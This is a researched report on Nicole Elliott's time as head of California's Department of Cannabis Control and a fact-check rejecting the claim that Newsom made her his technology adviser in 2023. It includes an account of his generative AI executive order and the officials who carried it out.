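In 2025 Elliott proposed a set of changes to the rules for growers, a modest version of the trimming she had promised as Newsom's adviser. The proposal, which the California Department of Cannabis Control announced as a way to end duplication, would repeal:

- energy and air-quality provisions that overlapped with the rules of the California Air Resources Board and local agencies;
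- a requirement that growers contact their county agricultural commissioner about pesticides;
- pest-management records that growers already had to keep for the county.

It would also add sanitation rules for all businesses that handle unpackaged cannabis. They would have to keep animals out of indoor work areas, clean tools and surfaces, and give workers gloves or a place to wash their hands.

The department's proposal to cut pesticide paperwork a year after a pesticide scandal looks odd. The department said growers still had to obey the same pesticide laws, which other agencies enforced. That is partly reasonable, because duplicate records don't make cannabis safer. But the Los Angeles Times had reported in December 2024 that growers were already telling the state about their use of prohibited pesticides, with little consequence, and the proposal didn't address this.

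### Jain's critique and Elliott's defense

Hirsh Jain, who runs Ananda Strategy, which advises many of California's leading cannabis brands, gave the harshest overall assessment of Elliott. In an opinion article, *New Top California Cannabis Regulator Appointed By Newsom*, he argued that many of the industry's deepest problems were regulatory failures by the DCC. He cited the pesticide scandal, burner distributors, poor oversight of grants, the whistleblower suit and the department's insistence that the market was healthy. He also accused the department of retaliating against critics, and said fear of retaliation had kept much of the industry quiet.

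The court's ruling on track and trace supports Jain's complaint about the database. The state auditor had criticized the $100 million in grants for moving businesses to annual licenses, but Jain appears to have confused these with the state's equity grants, which GO-Biz ran. His claim that sales had fallen more than 30% since 2021 seems to come from comparing taxable sales in 2021 with cannabis-only sales in 2025. Taxable sales fell about 17% over that period.

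He also conceded that a director can't change taxes or force cities to allow stores. Elsewhere, he told MJBizDaily that high taxes were the reason California had the lowest per-capita sales of any mature recreational market. If he is right, better management at the DCC could have had only a limited effect.

Elliott had given her side in her interview with Cal Poly Humboldt, before Jain's article appeared. She argued that the illegal market will last until consumers have enough access to legal cannabis at a price they accept, which may take more than five years in a large state. She also said that no industry enjoys regulation, so a regulator should expect complaints and lawsuits and be confident that each rule is justified. She noted that New York had received the same bad headlines as California in a shorter time.

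Her first point persuasively explains why illegal sellers survived, but her second is a weak answer to the main criticisms of her department. Swider and Lewis were both in the industry but weren't asking for less regulation. Swider wanted the department to act on contaminated products, and Lewis wanted it to use its tracking data to catch diversion.

### Her departure

Newsom announced Clint Kellum as the next director on the evening before Thanksgiving 2025. Jain thought Newsom had chosen that time to avoid attention. Elliott left at the end of the year. The track-and-trace ruling came in her last month, and the judge set a February 6 hearing on how to make the database comply with the law, leaving Kellum to fix it.

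## Whether Newsom appointed her technology adviser in 2023

No known public record shows that Newsom appointed Elliott his Senior Advisor on Technology in 2023, or that she ever handled technology for him. Documents from that year show her working at the Department of Cannabis Control, and other people were doing the technology work.

### Where the records place her

Elliott's "senior advisor" title was for her cannabis post at GO-Biz from 2019 to 2021. The career summary that Governor Gavin Newsom's office published when he appointed her director lists no technology job, so a move into that field would have been a sharp change.

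In February 2023 the DCC announced grants for cities and counties willing to license cannabis stores, and the Culver City Observer's *California Regulators Offer Grants to Local Governments to License Cannabis Retailers* (2023) quoted Elliott as director. MJBizDaily's *California expands grant funding to establish more local cannabis retail* (2023) still quoted her as director that September, six days after Newsom signed his order on generative AI.

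Sources from the following year also list Elliott as director. The *Department of Cannabis Control Annual Report 2024* (2024), published in February, lists her as director on its cover. *California seizes over $312M in unlicensed cannabis*, the department's release on its task force's 2023 results, gives her the same title. In August 2024, she commented as director on a raid on sellers of illegal packaging in the Toy District, in a state release carried by Publicnow (2024).

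There is one gap, in June 2023. When the department awarded the first of the retail grants on June 20, its release quoted Rasha Salama, Elliott's chief deputy, as acting director. Cannabis Law Report reprinted the release as *California Department of Cannabis Control announces funding to 18 local jurisdictions* (2023). The agenda for that month's meeting of the Cannabis Regulators Association (CANNRA) also listed Salama as acting director.

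The release doesn't explain the title "acting director," which can mean that the post is empty or that the director is away. The second meaning fits better here because Elliott was back as director by September, and Newsom didn't name anyone else to the job until November 2025 (*Governor Newsom announces appointments 11.26.2025*, 2025). When she resigned, MJBizDaily's *California cannabis czar announces departure* (2025) described her as director since 2021. Even if she spent part of that summer on another assignment, she was running the department again within a week of the AI order.

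### The governor's staff charts

Elliott's name is also missing from the charts of the governor's staff. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor’s Office Organizational Chart* (2023) is dated October 12, about five weeks after the order. It includes even the receptionist and the mailroom assistants. It lists senior advisers on subjects such as climate, homelessness and tribal negotiations, but none on technology. The office's April 2024 and March 2025 charts have no technology adviser either.

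This evidence has limits. The charts cover only the Governor's Office and omit the staff of GO-Biz, where Elliott had been cannabis adviser. GO-Biz had tasks under the AI order, so it could conceivably have had a technology adviser. Each chart also shows the staff on a single day, so someone could have joined and left between charts without appearing on either.

Governors don't announce every staff role. Elliott does not appear in *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 4.25.23* (2023) or *Governor Newsom Announces Appointments 6.9.23* (2023), but those are only two of the year's notices, so her absence proves little. The April notice does include two data scientists at the state's Office of Data and Innovation, one of them on a salary of $150,000. If the governor's office announced those hires, it would probably have announced a senior technology adviser too.

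An appointment notice, a payroll record or an entry on Elliott's résumé could still overturn this conclusion. Without one, there isn't enough evidence to report the claim as fact.

### Executive Order N-12-23

If Newsom had wanted a new technology adviser in 2023, the most likely reason would have been generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. On September 6, he signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-12-23* (2023), whose main aims were to study the development, uses and risks of generative AI and to create a careful process for deciding when state agencies should use it.

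The order's preamble mentions possible benefits in medicine and wildfire forecasting, and risks such as bioterrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias. The governor's office quoted Newsom in *Governor Newsom Signs Executive Order to Prepare California* as saying the state was "neither frozen by the fears nor hypnotized by the upside."

The order gave instructions to state agencies. It did not regulate AI companies, and it gave nobody a right to sue the state. These were its main tasks:

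| Deadline | Task | Agencies responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Early November 2023 | Report on the best uses of generative AI in state government and on its risks | Government Operations Agency, Department of Technology, Office of Data and Innovation, GO-Biz |
| Early November 2023 | List every current high-risk use | All departments, reporting to the Department of Technology |
| January 2024 | Write guidelines for buying and using the tools and for staff training | Government Operations, General Services, Technology, Cybersecurity Integration Center |
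| March 2024 | Analyze threats to critical energy infrastructure | Cybersecurity Integration Center, State Threat Assessment Center |
| March 2024 | Build "sandboxes", controlled environments for testing tools | Technology |
| July 2024 | Write guidelines for judging effects on vulnerable communities | Government Operations, Technology, Data and Innovation |
| July 2024 | Consider pilot projects | All state agencies under the governor |
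| July 2024 | Offer training to state workers | Government Operations, Technology, Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development |
| During 2024 | Hold a summit with UC Berkeley and Stanford | GO-Biz, Government Operations |
| January 2025 | Update the rules for approving projects, purchasing and contracts | Government Operations, General Services, Technology |
| January 2025 | Set criteria for judging the effect on state workers | Government Operations, Human Resources, Labor and Workforce Development |

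Some of these tasks were meant to build on one another. For example, a department might want a generative AI tool to help decide who receives housing aid, which would be a high-risk use because it affects access to an essential service. The department would first use the July 2024 guidelines to judge how the tool might affect vulnerable applicants, which would help it decide whether to go ahead. It could then try the tool in a sandbox. A pilot would measure whether the tool improved the public's access to services and helped employees do their jobs. If the department bought the tool, the revised contract terms would apply, and a senior manager would add it to the department's list of high-risk uses.

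The agencies were to give Newsom a classified briefing on the energy analysis and then publish recommendations where they could do so safely. The recommendations had to cover how to test and monitor AI systems for unintended behavior and keep them under effective human control.

Newsom did not create a post of technology adviser in the order or mention the Department of Cannabis Control. The order's general instructions still applied to the department because it was under his authority. It had to consider pilot projects and put a senior manager in charge of listing any high-risk uses, and its lawyers had to consider how generative AI might affect cannabis regulation. These duties are Elliott's only evident connection to the order, and the heads of other departments under the governor had the same connection.

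Newsom kept adding to this work after Elliott left the DCC. He signed another AI order in March 2026. *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026) listed the sandboxes and new purchasing methods among his earlier achievements. When he signed an order on AI and workers in May, his office said the 2023 order had made California the first state to act on generative AI policy (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026).

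### Who did the technology work

Amy Tong had the largest formal role in carrying out the 2023 order. She was secretary of the Government Operations Agency, which shared responsibility for seven of the eleven tasks in the table.

Tong had spent about 30 years in state government, much of it in technology. According to Industry Insider, she had run the data center at CalPERS, the state pension fund, and had been chief technology officer of the tax board and chief information officer of the state lottery. A California State University biography credits her with guiding the creation of more than 40 technology tools. During the COVID-19 pandemic, she led projects including systems to track hospital capacity and manage vaccination.

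After three years as secretary, Tong became senior counselor to the governor in early 2025 at Newsom's request, and Nick Maduros took over the agency. The staff charts list her new title but not her responsibilities, so they don't confirm that she continued to advise Newsom on technology, though her background makes it likely. By July 2026 she was no longer listed.

Jason Elliott, Newsom's deputy chief of staff, spoke publicly for the governor on AI. In an interview for Bloomberg Law's *California Will Temper AI Policy by Studying Industry Impact* (November 2023), he said Newsom intended to defend California's lead in the field. He said Newsom would decide case by case on AI bills that reached his desk, considering whether they might harm the economy. This approach to legislation was separate from the order's rules for state agencies.

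Jason Elliott worked on many subjects besides AI. Capitol Weekly described him as one of Newsom's most trusted allies and part of the governor's "Swiss army knife brigade." According to a biography at Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI and one of the two academic partners named in the order, he advised Newsom on a range of policy issues and on state operations. The biography highlights his work on housing and homelessness during the pandemic. He had no technology title, and one interview isn't enough to show that he ran AI policy day to day.

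Newsom's office later had an adviser with almost exactly the title in the claim. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor's Office Organizational Chart* (2025), dated November 25, lists Randi Michel as Senior Advisor for Technology, and the edition dated July 21, 2026 lists Michel under the same title. The March 2025 chart includes neither the title nor Michel's name, so the post was probably created between March and November of that year, while Nicole Elliott was still running the cannabis department.

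Chris Given has directed the California Department of Technology since Newsom appointed him in April 2026, according to *Governor Newsom announces appointments 4.29.2026* (2026).

### How the mistake may have happened

No document explains where the claim came from, so this explanation is inferred. The most likely source is confusion over a shared surname. In late 2023, a senior aide named Jason Elliott was telling reporters what Newsom thought about AI, and a careless reader could have attributed this to Nicole Elliott, the better-known regulator. Both also worked at San Francisco City Hall under Newsom and then Lee. Capitol Weekly's headline spells the aide's name "Jason Elliot", and some sources misspell Nicole Elliott's surname the same way.

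Nicole Elliott's job title could have added to the confusion. She had been a senior adviser to Newsom, and a later notice from his office listed that job under the Governor's Office itself. Someone who remembered the title but not the subject could have assumed it was technology, particularly after Michel took a post with a similar name. GO-Biz is another possible link, because Elliott had worked there and it was one of the agencies named in the AI order.

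Confusion with Jason Elliott, who shares her surname, better explains the year, since his interview was in 2023 and Michel's title came later. Confusion over Michel's title better explains the wording, and both mistakes could have contributed. Either way, Jason Elliott's remarks about AI and the economy described the governor's position, so they are not evidence of Nicole Elliott's views.
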